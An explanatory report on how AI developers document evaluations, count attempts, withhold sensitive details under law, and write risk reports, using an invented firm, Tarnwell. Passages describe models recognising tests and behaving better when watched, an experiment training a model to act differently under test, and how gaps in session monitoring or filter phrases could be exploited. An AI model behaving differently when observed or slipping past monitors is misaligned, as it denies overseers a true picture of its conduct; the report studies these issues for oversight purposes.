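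Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, the model came out ahead of experts on three of six tests and roughly level on the other three. (On one test the experts had faced a harder format, so that comparison favours the model.)

No report met the remaining seven criteria, which included sample questions, a full account of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain what combination of results would have led to a different verdict. Companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, and the science is young enough to justify that. Reed and colleagues suggest companies could still publish an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, without promising to follow it mechanically.

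These grades are too old to describe current cards, which are generally longer. But the threshold Mowshowitz asked for in Anthropic's biology trial was still missing in November 2026.

### What a number of attempts can show

Suppose testers ask a model to perform a dangerous task 50 times and it fails every time. The measured success rate is 0%, but a model that occasionally succeeds can also fail 50 times in a row. If the true rate were 5.8%, the chance of 50 straight failures would be (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore rule out rates above 5.8% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out a true rate of 3%.

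For *n* failures and no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate, *p*, is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3 ÷ *n*. The limit is 5.8% after 50 failures and about 1% after 300. If 200 people a year attempted the task with the model's help, a 5.8% success rate would mean about 12 successes a year, and a 1% rate would mean two.

This is a one-sided limit. For 50 failures, the upper limit would be 7.1% with a two-sided interval, the kind used for the 13% figure in Tarnwell's risk register, so a card should state which one it uses. More attempts reduce only the uncertainty due to chance, and 300 failures with a bad prompt reveal little about what the model would do with a good one.

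The second calculation is the chance of at least one success over repeated attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time may still be dangerous because an attacker can keep trying. Ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. After 30 attempts it is about 96%.

Whether this applies depends on what the 10% means. The model might have a one-in-ten chance of solving each task, in which case ten attempts per task would raise the share solved to about 65%. Or it might always solve the same 10 tasks out of 100 and never solve the other 90, in which case the share would stay at 10%. Testers have to repeat each task to find out which is true. To benefit from repeated attempts, attackers must also be able to tell when one has succeeded. Someone breaking into a network knows when they are in, but someone with ten laboratory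 protocols could spend months finding out whether any of them works.

| Result | Misleading report | Honest report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No successes in 50 attempts | "The model cannot perform this task." | "The model failed all 50 attempts with refusals removed. Its true success rate could be up to 5.8% (one-sided 95% limit)." |
| 10% success per attempt, with each task repeated | "The model fails nine times out of ten." | "The model succeeded in 10% of single attempts. Given ten attempts at each task, it solved 65% of tasks at least once." |

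Companies have an incentive to report high coding scores, which attract customers, and low hacking scores, which cause less alarm. They can do both in the same model card by reporting the best of ten attempts for coding but a single attempt for hacking. Readers should check whether the developer counted attempts the same way for both.

An honestly reported uncertainty range can be wide. METR's best estimate was that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could succeed half the time on tasks that take a human 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Another model with a best estimate of three hours might well be no better.

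### Why scores from different developers rarely line up

Free Systems, which makes the trading cards described in the previous section, ran into this problem when it tried to compare developers' results. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) started from 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. They found that two releases could both include long tables of results and still provide little evidence for comparing them directly.

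Developers often run their own tests, sometimes for the good reason that older tests miss the abilities or risks they care about. Even when two companies report scores on the same benchmark, they may have used different versions, subsets of tasks, tools or amounts of reasoning. Scores on several familiar benchmarks are also bunched near the maximum, so small differences mean little. Replacing them with harder benchmarks solves that problem but makes it difficult to compare new models with old ones.

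Settings can affect scores even within one company. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but their scores on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, differ by 5.1 points in Anthropic's table. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards interfering with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The highest effort setting also doesn't always give the best score. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its card for an earlier Fable model, which had scored best on one benchmark at "high" effort rather than "max".

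The *Evaluation Cards* database shows that readers can rarely check such settings. Reuel and colleagues looked at about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The missing settings usually included the maximum length of the model's answers and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. The database had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none.

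Some of these gaps may come from the database itself. Much of its content comes from leaderboards and automatic conversion, so it could miss a setting that a developer mentions on page 80 of a system card. Such gaps are still a problem for anyone who wants to compare many models.

Most results also have no second source, since for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 showed differences above the researchers' 5% threshold. The researchers didn't adjust for chance, so some of these differences may be noise. Even so, a buyer shouldn't read much into a three-point lead when the scores come from two companies' separate cards. Results from one evaluator that ran both models under the same conditions are a better basis for comparison.

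### Which topics release reports cover

Developers also choose which tests to report. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared later, mostly from outsiders. The study scored each on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result.

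Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because the researchers found the third-party evaluations by searching for these topics, while a release report got a zero for every topic it skipped. The developers' score is low even without the comparison. Among the large companies, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51.

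Coverage of some topics has declined. Environmental reporting fell from an average of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one in the study. Bias reporting across all developers recovered in the last quarter studied, though that quarter included only 11 models.

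The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit developers. One said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they don't want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content got the most consistent coverage, and interviewees linked this to companies' fear for their reputations.

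Outsiders can test a model for bias without the developer's help, but they can't measure the energy a company used for training or find out what it paid its moderators. Only 8% of the release reports covered moderation and labelling work, and outside studies hardly covered it either. Regulators who want this information will probably have to require companies to disclose it. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois won't help much, because they concentrate on catastrophic risk.

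### When the model recognises the test

Even a well-documented test can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would with real users. This is hard to avoid. According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, many of the relevant risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models. A model given such a task could therefore reasonably infer that it is being tested.

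The institute uses two measures of whether a model recognizes tests. Its researchers count how often the model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested, and they ask it to tell test transcripts from real ones. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that system cards typically report the first kind of measure. A second AI model reads the tested model's written reasoning and flags any mention of a test. This method misses recognition that the tested model doesn't write down.

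Anthropic now also looks inside the model for signs that it recognises it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method used in the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that recognition appeared to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

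The card contains little information about how the recognition changed those choices. cheema objects that readers therefore don't know how much to adjust Anthropic's conclusions about the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This criticism seems fair, although Anthropic's disclosure is unusually specific.

A misbehaviour rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model recognised that it was being tested. As a rough example, suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test transcripts, recognises 43% of them as tests, and always behaves well in those. Its misbehaviour rate in the other 57% is then 1% ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8%. If it recognises 95% as tests, the same 1% overall means a rate of 20% in the rest. This assumes that the recognised and unrecognised tests are otherwise alike. An average recognition rate for a whole audit can hide a test that the model almost always recognises,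 so developers should report the rate separately for each important test.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another, on open-weight models, that found at most small effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

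The same paper describes a possible remedy. Researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. A developer could run its most important tests with and without such an adjustment and publish both results. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison because they lack access to the model's internals. STREAM has no criterion for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, and adding one would be sensible.

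### Giving detail without spoiling the test

Developers have two good reasons to withhold some details of a test. The first is that the details can help people do harm. A question about modifying a pathogen, together with an excellent answer, is itself advice on making a weapon, and a list of prompts that got past the safeguards would help attackers. The second is that published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then answer from memory. This problem, called contamination, usually makes a model look more capable than it is in a test of dangerous knowledge, so the test overstates the danger, but it can make a model look safer than it is in a test of good behaviour.

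Developers can deal with both problems by withholding most questions and publishing one with the dangerous parts blacked out. In the sample question from McCaslin and colleagues, the pathogen and the trait to enhance are hidden, but readers can see that it asks for genetic targets, step-by-step procedures, safety measures and a way to verify the result. They also learn that the question is of about average difficulty. A sample like this would have helped Reed and colleagues, who couldn't tell whether a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge in the Claude Opus 4 report required simple recall or planning.

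Summary statistics, such as average scores by topic and the number of refusals, give an attacker even less information, but they don't help a reader judge whether the questions were good.

STREAM allows a developer to show the most sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement about them. The report then loses no marks for omitting them. A useful statement would specify what the third party saw and whether the elicitation followed good practice.

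The value of such a statement depends on how freely the evaluator can speak. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because the work had involved confidential information. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk before release, has published the principles it follows in every assessment. These principles build on a common standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers who can't see the test can at least check an evaluator's conduct against rules like these.

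These concerns apply to only a few of STREAM's criteria. An attacker gains nothing from learning how many questions a test had, how many times the developer ran it, how well experts did or how wide the confidence interval was. A developer can usually also publish the score that would have stopped a release without revealing any of the questions.

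## Deciding what to withhold

Figures such as the number of test runs are safe to publish, but Tarnwell has to think harder about whether to publish the questions in its biology test, how its filters work, messages from customers and details of how it trained the model. Companies have good reasons to keep some of this private, but they can also use any of those reasons to hide something embarrassing.

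### Good reasons and how companies can abuse them

The clearest reason to withhold something is that it would help a reader cause harm. The answer key to a test of a model's biology knowledge could do that, but the model's score wouldn't. A company with a bad result can blur this difference by calling the whole test too dangerous to discuss. To check whether an item is dangerous, the company can ask a biosecurity specialist from outside the product team what an attacker could do with it that they couldn't do before. If the specialist can't think of anything, the company needs a different reason to withhold the item.

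Details that would help someone defeat the company's security or safeguards need similar care. If Tarnwell published the phrases its filters look for, attackers would avoid them. But a company could also use secrecy to hide that it has no safeguards. A company can usually report how often a safeguard fails without explaining how to beat it. For example, Tarnwell can report that 2 of 200 disguised requests got through without publishing those two requests. If a company won't publish even the failure rate, it should explain why, and "we are still fixing the problem" is a good reason only for a short time.

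Personal data appears in transcripts, incident files and the names of testers. A company can misuse privacy as a reason to withhold a whole incident when it only needed to remove the names. But removing names isn't always enough. If Tarnwell reports one incident at a hospital in Dublin, the staff there will probably know whom it involves. Giving only the sector and the half-year in which it happened would normally prevent this.

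A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A new training method can easily qualify. But companies may also claim secrecy for basic facts about how a system works, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that such claims can get in the way of the EU's transparency duties for high-risk systems. One way to assess a secrecy claim is to ask what a competitor could build or improve with the information. Disclosing a failed safety test, for example, may reduce the company's sales without giving competitors anything they can use.

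In 2026 the risk that a finding could speed up other developers became another prominent reason to withhold it. Anthropic gave this reason for removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This is partly a safety argument, because if AI development is already dangerously fast, a technique that makes it faster is dangerous too. But a company would also want to keep the same technique from its competitors for profit, and outsiders may need to know about it to judge how fast the company is moving.

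One way to check a decision to withhold information is to ask whether the company publishes similar information when it is good news. If it advertises how much faster its engineers work with a new model, it can't plausibly withhold a similar figure just because an evaluator finds it alarming. Separating the size of a speed-up from the method behind it also helps, because competitors gain much more from the method, though they gain something from learning that a large speed-up is possible.

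### What the law allows

A California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), lets a frontier developer redact the documents it has to publish if this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

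Redacting part of a report doesn't excuse misleading statements in the rest. Suppose Tarnwell removed its May test, in which the model broke into the simulated network in 6 of 40 runs, but kept the claim that the model rarely succeeds. The published text could then violate the act's ban on misleading statements, even if Tarnwell had a good reason for the redaction.

The rule has a large gap, because the act requires only summaries of large developers' risk assessments. A developer can leave an awkward result out of a summary without redacting it, so it doesn't have to explain the omission. The ban on misleading statements is the main limit on this. The redaction rule also doesn't cover voluntary publications. Under the terms of METR's assessment, for example, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much broader category than California's list.

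In the EU, the most sensitive documents go to authorities instead of the public, so the law focuses on how recipients handle them. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 78*, the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act must keep what they receive confidential. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must store it securely, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The developer may therefore end up with the only complete copy. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the aim is to help the authorities trust one another and cooperate.

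Article 78 doesn't entitle a developer to refuse a valid request. If the AI Office asks how Tarnwell trained its model, Tarnwell has to answer, and the AI Office has to protect any trade secrets in the answer. Authorities can still issue warnings about a dangerous product. A separate EU directive also makes exceptions to trade secret protection, including for people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

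| Reason for withholding | Redaction in documents required by SB 53 | Confidentiality under Article 78 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would help someone cause harm | Allowed for public safety or national security | Authorities must protect public and national security |
| Would help someone defeat security or safeguards | Allowed for the developer's cybersecurity or public safety | Same, and often confidential business information too |
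| Personal data | Allowed if another law requires it | Not on the list, but EU data protection law applies |
| Trade secrets | Allowed | Authorities must protect them, including source code |
| Could speed up other developers | Only if it is also a trade secret or threatens public safety or national security | Mostly as a trade secret or confidential business information |
| Embarrassing | Not allowed | Not a ground in itself |

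The public can still obtain information that a government holds through a records request, unless the law exempts that information. California exempts incident reports, summaries of assessments of the risks from internal use of AI models, and whistleblowers' reports from its Public Records Act. Within the state's Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need may see the material on internal use. The state may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first strongly consider the risks to security and trade secrets. Under the EU's separate law on access to documents, the Commission can refuse a request if disclosure would harm commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

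Such exemptions probably make companies more candid, since few would describe an incident in detail if a competitor could request the report a week later. But they also prevent journalists from checking whether a company gave the public and the state the same account. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised, aggregated report on incidents. That should give the public a rough idea of how often incidents happen, but not which companies had them.

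### The case for openness

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Cotra works at METR but was expressing personal views. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they could read the evidence and reach their own view on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluator's judgment.

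Publishing more detail would help rival developers first. Companies find it socially and legally hard to share detailed information with competitors in private, so their researchers read each other's papers, system cards and risk reports to learn how to train and monitor models safely. Cotra, who often talks to these researchers, finds that these documents rarely contain enough practical detail. Kolt and colleagues proposed confidential sharing between rivals, but Cotra writes that companies have tried this and found it very difficult.

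Outside scientists could then help decide what counts as safe enough. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain from moving fast than a company's employees. Cotra expects this to lead the industry to a different trade-off between safety and speed.

Publishing the methods and evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator spends a month inside a company and publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it was thorough, and the company could choose a friendly evaluator with little risk of being found out.

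The public can sometimes use information about AI capabilities directly. In January 2025, METR gave the example of image generators that can produce extremely realistic pictures of any scene. People who know that such tools exist can be suitably suspicious of pictures, which makes them harder to fool. METR also argued that companies can put the public at risk by developing and using a powerful model internally, without anyone outside knowing or agreeing to it. It accepted that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, and that keeping a model's abilities secret gives some protection. But it wanted companies at least to publish how they decide to build more powerful models, how they will disclose dangerous capabilities, and how they reduce the risks of internal use.

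Confidentiality can also make an investigation worse, even if the evaluator sees a lot of material. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes how METR prepared a report on the risk of losing control of AI at several companies. METR had to justify each question in advance by explaining its connection to that risk. This ruled out open requests such as "describe your training process in detail", which might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a very small group at METR could discuss all the material, and when more people saw it, they raised many new points.

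This is one insider's account, and evaluators naturally want more access. But the problem it describes is plausible, since reviewers are bound to miss things if they can't ask open questions or talk to colleagues.

Cotra's July essay discusses a much more radical idea, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, included in a proposed agreement between the US and China. Roughly speaking, anyone could see whatever an AI company's researchers can see and run the same experiments, but the model weights and customer data would stay protected. Cotra likes the idea but admits that it would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and erase much of the US lead over China. METR also withheld some material from its report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, describing its methods but keeping its prompts and code private.

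### The case for restraint

The main argument against openness is that it helps competitors catch up, and a company with competitors close behind may be afraid to slow down. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives the example of a company that has built a very advanced AI and needs another six months to make it safe. The company can take the six months if it is well ahead, but if several others have the same algorithms, it may lose its lead by waiting. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

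A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system worse at its job. A company with a large lead could accept an AI that is safe but slow, at least temporarily, but one with a small lead would lose customers or influence to a competitor with a faster and riskier system.

Bostrom focused mainly on openness about scientific ideas, algorithms and source code, and thought its effect would depend on timing. Ideas published long before anyone builds very advanced AI will have spread anyway by the time they matter. The argument for restraint is therefore stronger now than in 2017, particularly for research that speeds up AI development.

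Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance. He also gives a good reason to involve outsiders. Developers get constant feedback on what their AI can do but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders can correct some of that optimism.

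Bostrom and Cotra agree on much of what a company should publish, including its safety methods. They disagree most about information that shows how dangerous a model is but also helps competitors, such as detailed evidence of how AI speeds up a company's research. Whether a company should publish such information depends on how much competitors would learn from it and whether they would use it to become safer or faster. Companies know better than outsiders how much competitors would learn, but they have an obvious interest in exaggerating it.

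A reasonable compromise is to publish the size of the effect, its uncertainty and the kind of evidence behind it, and to show the underlying methods to an evaluator. But Cotra's objection still applies, because readers must trust the evaluator's judgment if the most informative evidence stays private. The compromise therefore works best if at least two evaluators see the evidence and are free to disagree in public.

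### How far the comparison with software flaws goes

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program usually tells the maker privately, allows a set period, often 90 days, to fix it, and then publishes the details. Publication puts pressure on the maker, lets users know they should update, and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake. Much of the debate about disclosure in AI draws on this practice.

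Some of the practice of responsibly disclosing software flaws fits AI well. If a tester finds a phrase that gets past Tarnwell's filters, Tarnwell can fix the filters on its own servers, and every customer gets the fix at once. It can then publish the phrase so that other developers can check their own filters. METR's January 2025 essay applies the same logic to what a model can do. Responsible disclosure doesn't mean announcing a software flaw on the day it is discovered, and the same may be true of a dangerous capability.

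The comparison is much weaker when there is nothing to fix or no quick fix. Nobody can send out an update that protects people against a new pathogen. A vaccine takes months at best, and people have to agree to take it. Developers also can't recall a model once they have released its weights. Even for a hosted model, blocking one jailbreak phrase may leave thousands of variants that still work, perhaps including on other companies' models.

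Attackers also differ in what they could have found out on their own. Skilled hackers constantly search popular software for flaws, so they may already know about one when someone publishes it. Few people who want to make a biological weapon could have written an expert's answer key themselves. Disclosure often favours defenders in software, but a developer can't assume it will in AI.

In an early case of withholding, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest version, because it was worried about uses such as fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had published a model of similar size.

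Staged release gave researchers some time to study misuse before the full GPT-2 model came out, though GPT-2 is very weak by current standards and the worries about it now look exaggerated. The students' work showed that such a delay can be short, because it ends once someone else reproduces the model. OpenAI was withholding the model itself, while most current disputes are about evidence, which is often harder to reproduce because outsiders don't have the company's logs.

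### Choosing who gets what

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are a form of tiered disclosure. Sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality, according to *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026). A developer can sort its own record similarly by asking five questions about each item.

1. **Who could misuse it, and how?** The answer should name a type of person and what they would do. "Bad actors" is too vague. For test questions, contamination is a risk as well.
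2. **What does it add to what is already public?** A textbook method adds little. A collection of harmless facts can add a lot if it saves someone months of searching.
3. **Who needs it, and for which decision?** An evaluator may need to see a test question to judge how hard it is, while a customer only needs the result.
4. **Would a less specific version be enough?** A failure rate can often replace the examples, and a range can replace an exact number.
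5. **When can it come out?** The developer should name an event, such as the end of an investigation, or a date on which it will decide again.

If nobody can give a convincing answer to the first question, and no law or contract requires secrecy, the developer should publish the item without going further. Otherwise, outsiders would have to prove that they need each piece of information, which is the problem Cotra describes. For the same reason, an evaluator should be able to ask open questions and look around a little, even if it can't predict what it will find. A June 2025 note listed in METR's *Updates* covers which information is relevant to outsiders trying to see the risks from frontier models.

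Every additional recipient can leak the information. METR sorts what it receives into six levels of confidentiality, from public to closed to most of its staff. It gives unreleased models animal codenames such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers involved in an evaluation can see what the model writes. Its staff also learn not to confirm that they *don't* have access to a model, because people could work out by elimination which models they do have. Even so, METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they didn't reach any sensitive information.

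Developers can also reveal information by staying silent. If Tarnwell announces every month that it has had no security incidents and then suddenly declines to comment, people will infer that it has had one. It should decide in advance what it will report and how often.

The person whose work looks bad in a document shouldn't decide alone what to remove from it. For each removal, the company should record the reason, who approved it, who received the full version, and when it will review the decision. A good public notice might read: "We removed two paragraphs on how our filters recognise disguised requests, because attackers could use them. The failure rate is in the table above. An outside evaluator has read the full text. We will review this in September." This is much more useful to readers than "redacted for security reasons".

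The evaluator can add its own statement, as METR has done for Anthropic. METR (2026) says it received the unredacted sabotage report for its review of Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR promised to describe every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

### Five decisions at Tarnwell

In this invented example, set in the summer of 2027, Tarnwell has five items to sort. Its safety framework now includes a 10% threshold for simulated break-ins.

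| Item | Main recipient | What others get | When to decide again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model passed the 10% threshold, with 6 successes in 40 runs | Public | The AI Office gets the result first, with the updated Model Report | Publish once the new restriction on security work is in place |
| An expert's laboratory protocol, used in a biology test | Evaluator | The public gets the scores and a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out | Every year, though it may never be safe to publish |
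| Tarnwell monitors 98% of customer sessions and 70% of internal ones | Public | An evaluator learns which sessions go unmonitored | When Tarnwell has closed the gaps |
| Three safety incidents since April, one of them still open | Authority | The public gets a count every six months | When the investigation ends |
| The layout of the network that stores the model weights | Internal | An evaluator can inspect it on site; the public gets a general description | When Tarnwell replaces the network |

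**The threshold result** shows that the model is fairly good at breaking into networks, which an attacker could find out by trying it. Customers need the result to understand why Tarnwell is restricting automated security work, and other developers may want to repeat the test with the same agent software. Tarnwell can reasonably wait to publish it until the restriction is in place, but that should take days, not months. If it needs longer, it should reconsider keeping the model available for this work.

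**The laboratory protocol** could help someone who has some training but lacks an expert's practical knowledge. An evaluator still needs the protocol to check that the task is realistic and the answer key is right. Tarnwell should choose an evaluator with biosecurity expertise and provide access to the protocol on a computer with no internet connection.

**The share of monitored use** is harder to decide. Tarnwell had 9 million customer sessions and 1 million internal ones, so it could truthfully say it monitors about 95% of all use. This would hide the much lower share for internal use, where Tarnwell's own AI agents work on its code and a misbehaving agent could do the most damage. Tarnwell should therefore publish both figures.

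The security team might object that publishing the 70% figure would alert a dishonest employee to gaps in the monitoring. How much that helps the employee depends on how Tarnwell chooses which sessions to monitor. If it picks them at random, someone who needs five sessions has only a 0.3⁵ chance, or about 0.2%, of avoiding the monitors every time. If the unmonitored 30% always comes from one tool, anyone who knows which tool can avoid the monitors completely. The percentage is fairly safe to publish in both cases, but the name of the tool isn't. An evaluator should be given the name and check whether the tool can do anything dangerous.

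**The incident count** could help an intruder if Tarnwell updates it immediately. If the number doesn't go up after a break-in, the intruder can guess that Tarnwell hasn't noticed, and if it does, they may start deleting evidence. Authorities need the details straight away, at least for incidents the law requires Tarnwell to report, because they may have to warn others. The public can wait for a count that comes out on a fixed date every six months and defines what Tarnwell counts as an incident. Incidents that are still open can wait for a later count, as long as the current one says it leaves them out. Tarnwell should set a maximum delay, perhaps a year, so that it can't leave out an embarrassing case indefinitely by keeping it open.

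**The security layout** would help a thief decide where to start, and hardly anyone outside Tarnwell needs it. But customers and the public need some reason to believe the weights are safe. Tarnwell can name the security standard it follows, say whether outside testers have tried to break in, and report how many serious weaknesses they found and how many it has fixed. An outside security team can study the layout in Tarnwell's offices without taking a copy. Even an old layout may be worth protecting, because companies often reuse parts of one network in the next.

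Neither of the two items that Tarnwell keeps private would embarrass it, and the three that might all reach the public in some form. Not every company's list will be this clear-cut, but if most of what a company withholds would make it look bad, its board should have someone independent re-examine the reasons for withholding it.

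## Writing a risk report and having it checked

Tarnwell has now published its test results, explained how it got them and given reasons for what it left out, but readers still don't know whether anything the company is running is dangerous. A developer writes a risk report to answer that question with a step-by-step argument, so a reader who disagrees can point to the step that fails.

Developers write system cards for models they release. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The company calls it Model 2 and doesn't plan to release it. A model like that may never get a card, even if employees use it every day to write code and run experiments.

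Reporting on each model separately also makes it easy to miss the total risk. Suppose Tarnwell runs three models and estimates that each will lead to 0.03 successful attacks a year on hospitals or utilities. Each is under the company's limit of 0.05, so the risk would look acceptable in each report. If different people attack with each model, the total is 0.09, almost twice the limit. If the same attackers pick whichever model works best, the total is closer to 0.03. Tarnwell has to work out which is nearer the truth, and it probably won't if it only looks at one model at a time.

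### What the EU's Model Report contains

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice write a Model Report for each model that poses systemic risk. Its list of contents is a good template for any risk report.

| Part | What the developer includes |
| --- | --- |
| Model description | How it built the model, what the model can do, and how people use it, including to develop or oversee other models |
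| Reasons for going ahead | Why the remaining risk is acceptable and by what margin; what would undermine that argument; how the company made the decision and whether outsiders had a say |
| Risk analysis | The risks it identified, its assumptions and uncertainty, test results and methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
| Safeguards | Its safety and security measures and their limits |
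| Outside reports | Reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation of why there are none |
| Changes in the risk landscape | Developments that could alter the assessment, such as a new training method |

Requiring random samples is useful because a developer that chooses its own examples will tend to choose flattering ones. The developer must also state in advance what would undermine its argument, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

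The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless a national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days after release, but it has to immediately supply its reasons for going ahead. It updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The public normally gets at most a summary, so the fullest public risk reports are Anthropic's.

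### Anthropic's reports since 2025

Anthropic started with a pilot risk report in October 2025, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described as practice for obligations the company might have later. It covered one danger, that a model might act on its own against its developer's wishes and so contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. The report mostly covered evidence up to 20 August, when Anthropic sent the main draft to reviewers, so it was already two months out of date when it was published.

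In February 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and then its first general Risk Report, which is more than 100 pages long. The general report's appendices list every Claude model by release date and describe how the company monitors its employees' use of them. Anthropic redacted one appendix so thoroughly that even its title is missing from the table of contents.

The second Risk Report, from 14 August 2026, has 186 pages and covers the period up to 15 July. It discloses several things that Anthropic would have had commercial reasons to keep quiet, the most serious of which is probably a gap in its protection against biological misuse. The company's classifiers, filters meant to block help with biological weapons, didn't run on chats with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. There were 133 million of these chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran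 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic didn't notice the gap for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is, the discovery led the company to retroactively revise its rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

The February report relied partly on a false belief about which chats the filters covered. Readers couldn't have found the mistake from the report alone, and Anthropic found it only by checking its own systems. A risk report should therefore explain how the company knows that each safeguard is switched on and when someone last checked.

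Anthropic also redacted one incident entirely from the August report. Readers can see that something happened, but they can't judge how serious it was or whether it should have changed a rating.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot of alarming information that it didn't have to. He called the August report a "moderately positive update overall", on the assumption that the company wasn't silently omitting the worst of it. That assumption is hard to test from outside, but the contractor gap is decent evidence for it, since a company that wanted to hide bad news would have hidden that first.

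### From a staff survey to a "very low" rating

The February report's section on automated research shows how a chain of argument can fail even if its conclusion is right. Anthropic was assessing the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would automate research and development in some field and so bring about a catastrophe. Its argument went roughly like this:

1. Anthropic asked employees who used the model what it could do.
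2. From their answers, it concluded that the model couldn't automate research.
3. It therefore rated the risk of a catastrophe as very low.

METR, which published a review of this section in May 2026, found problems with both inferences. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because few people took part, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's own research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

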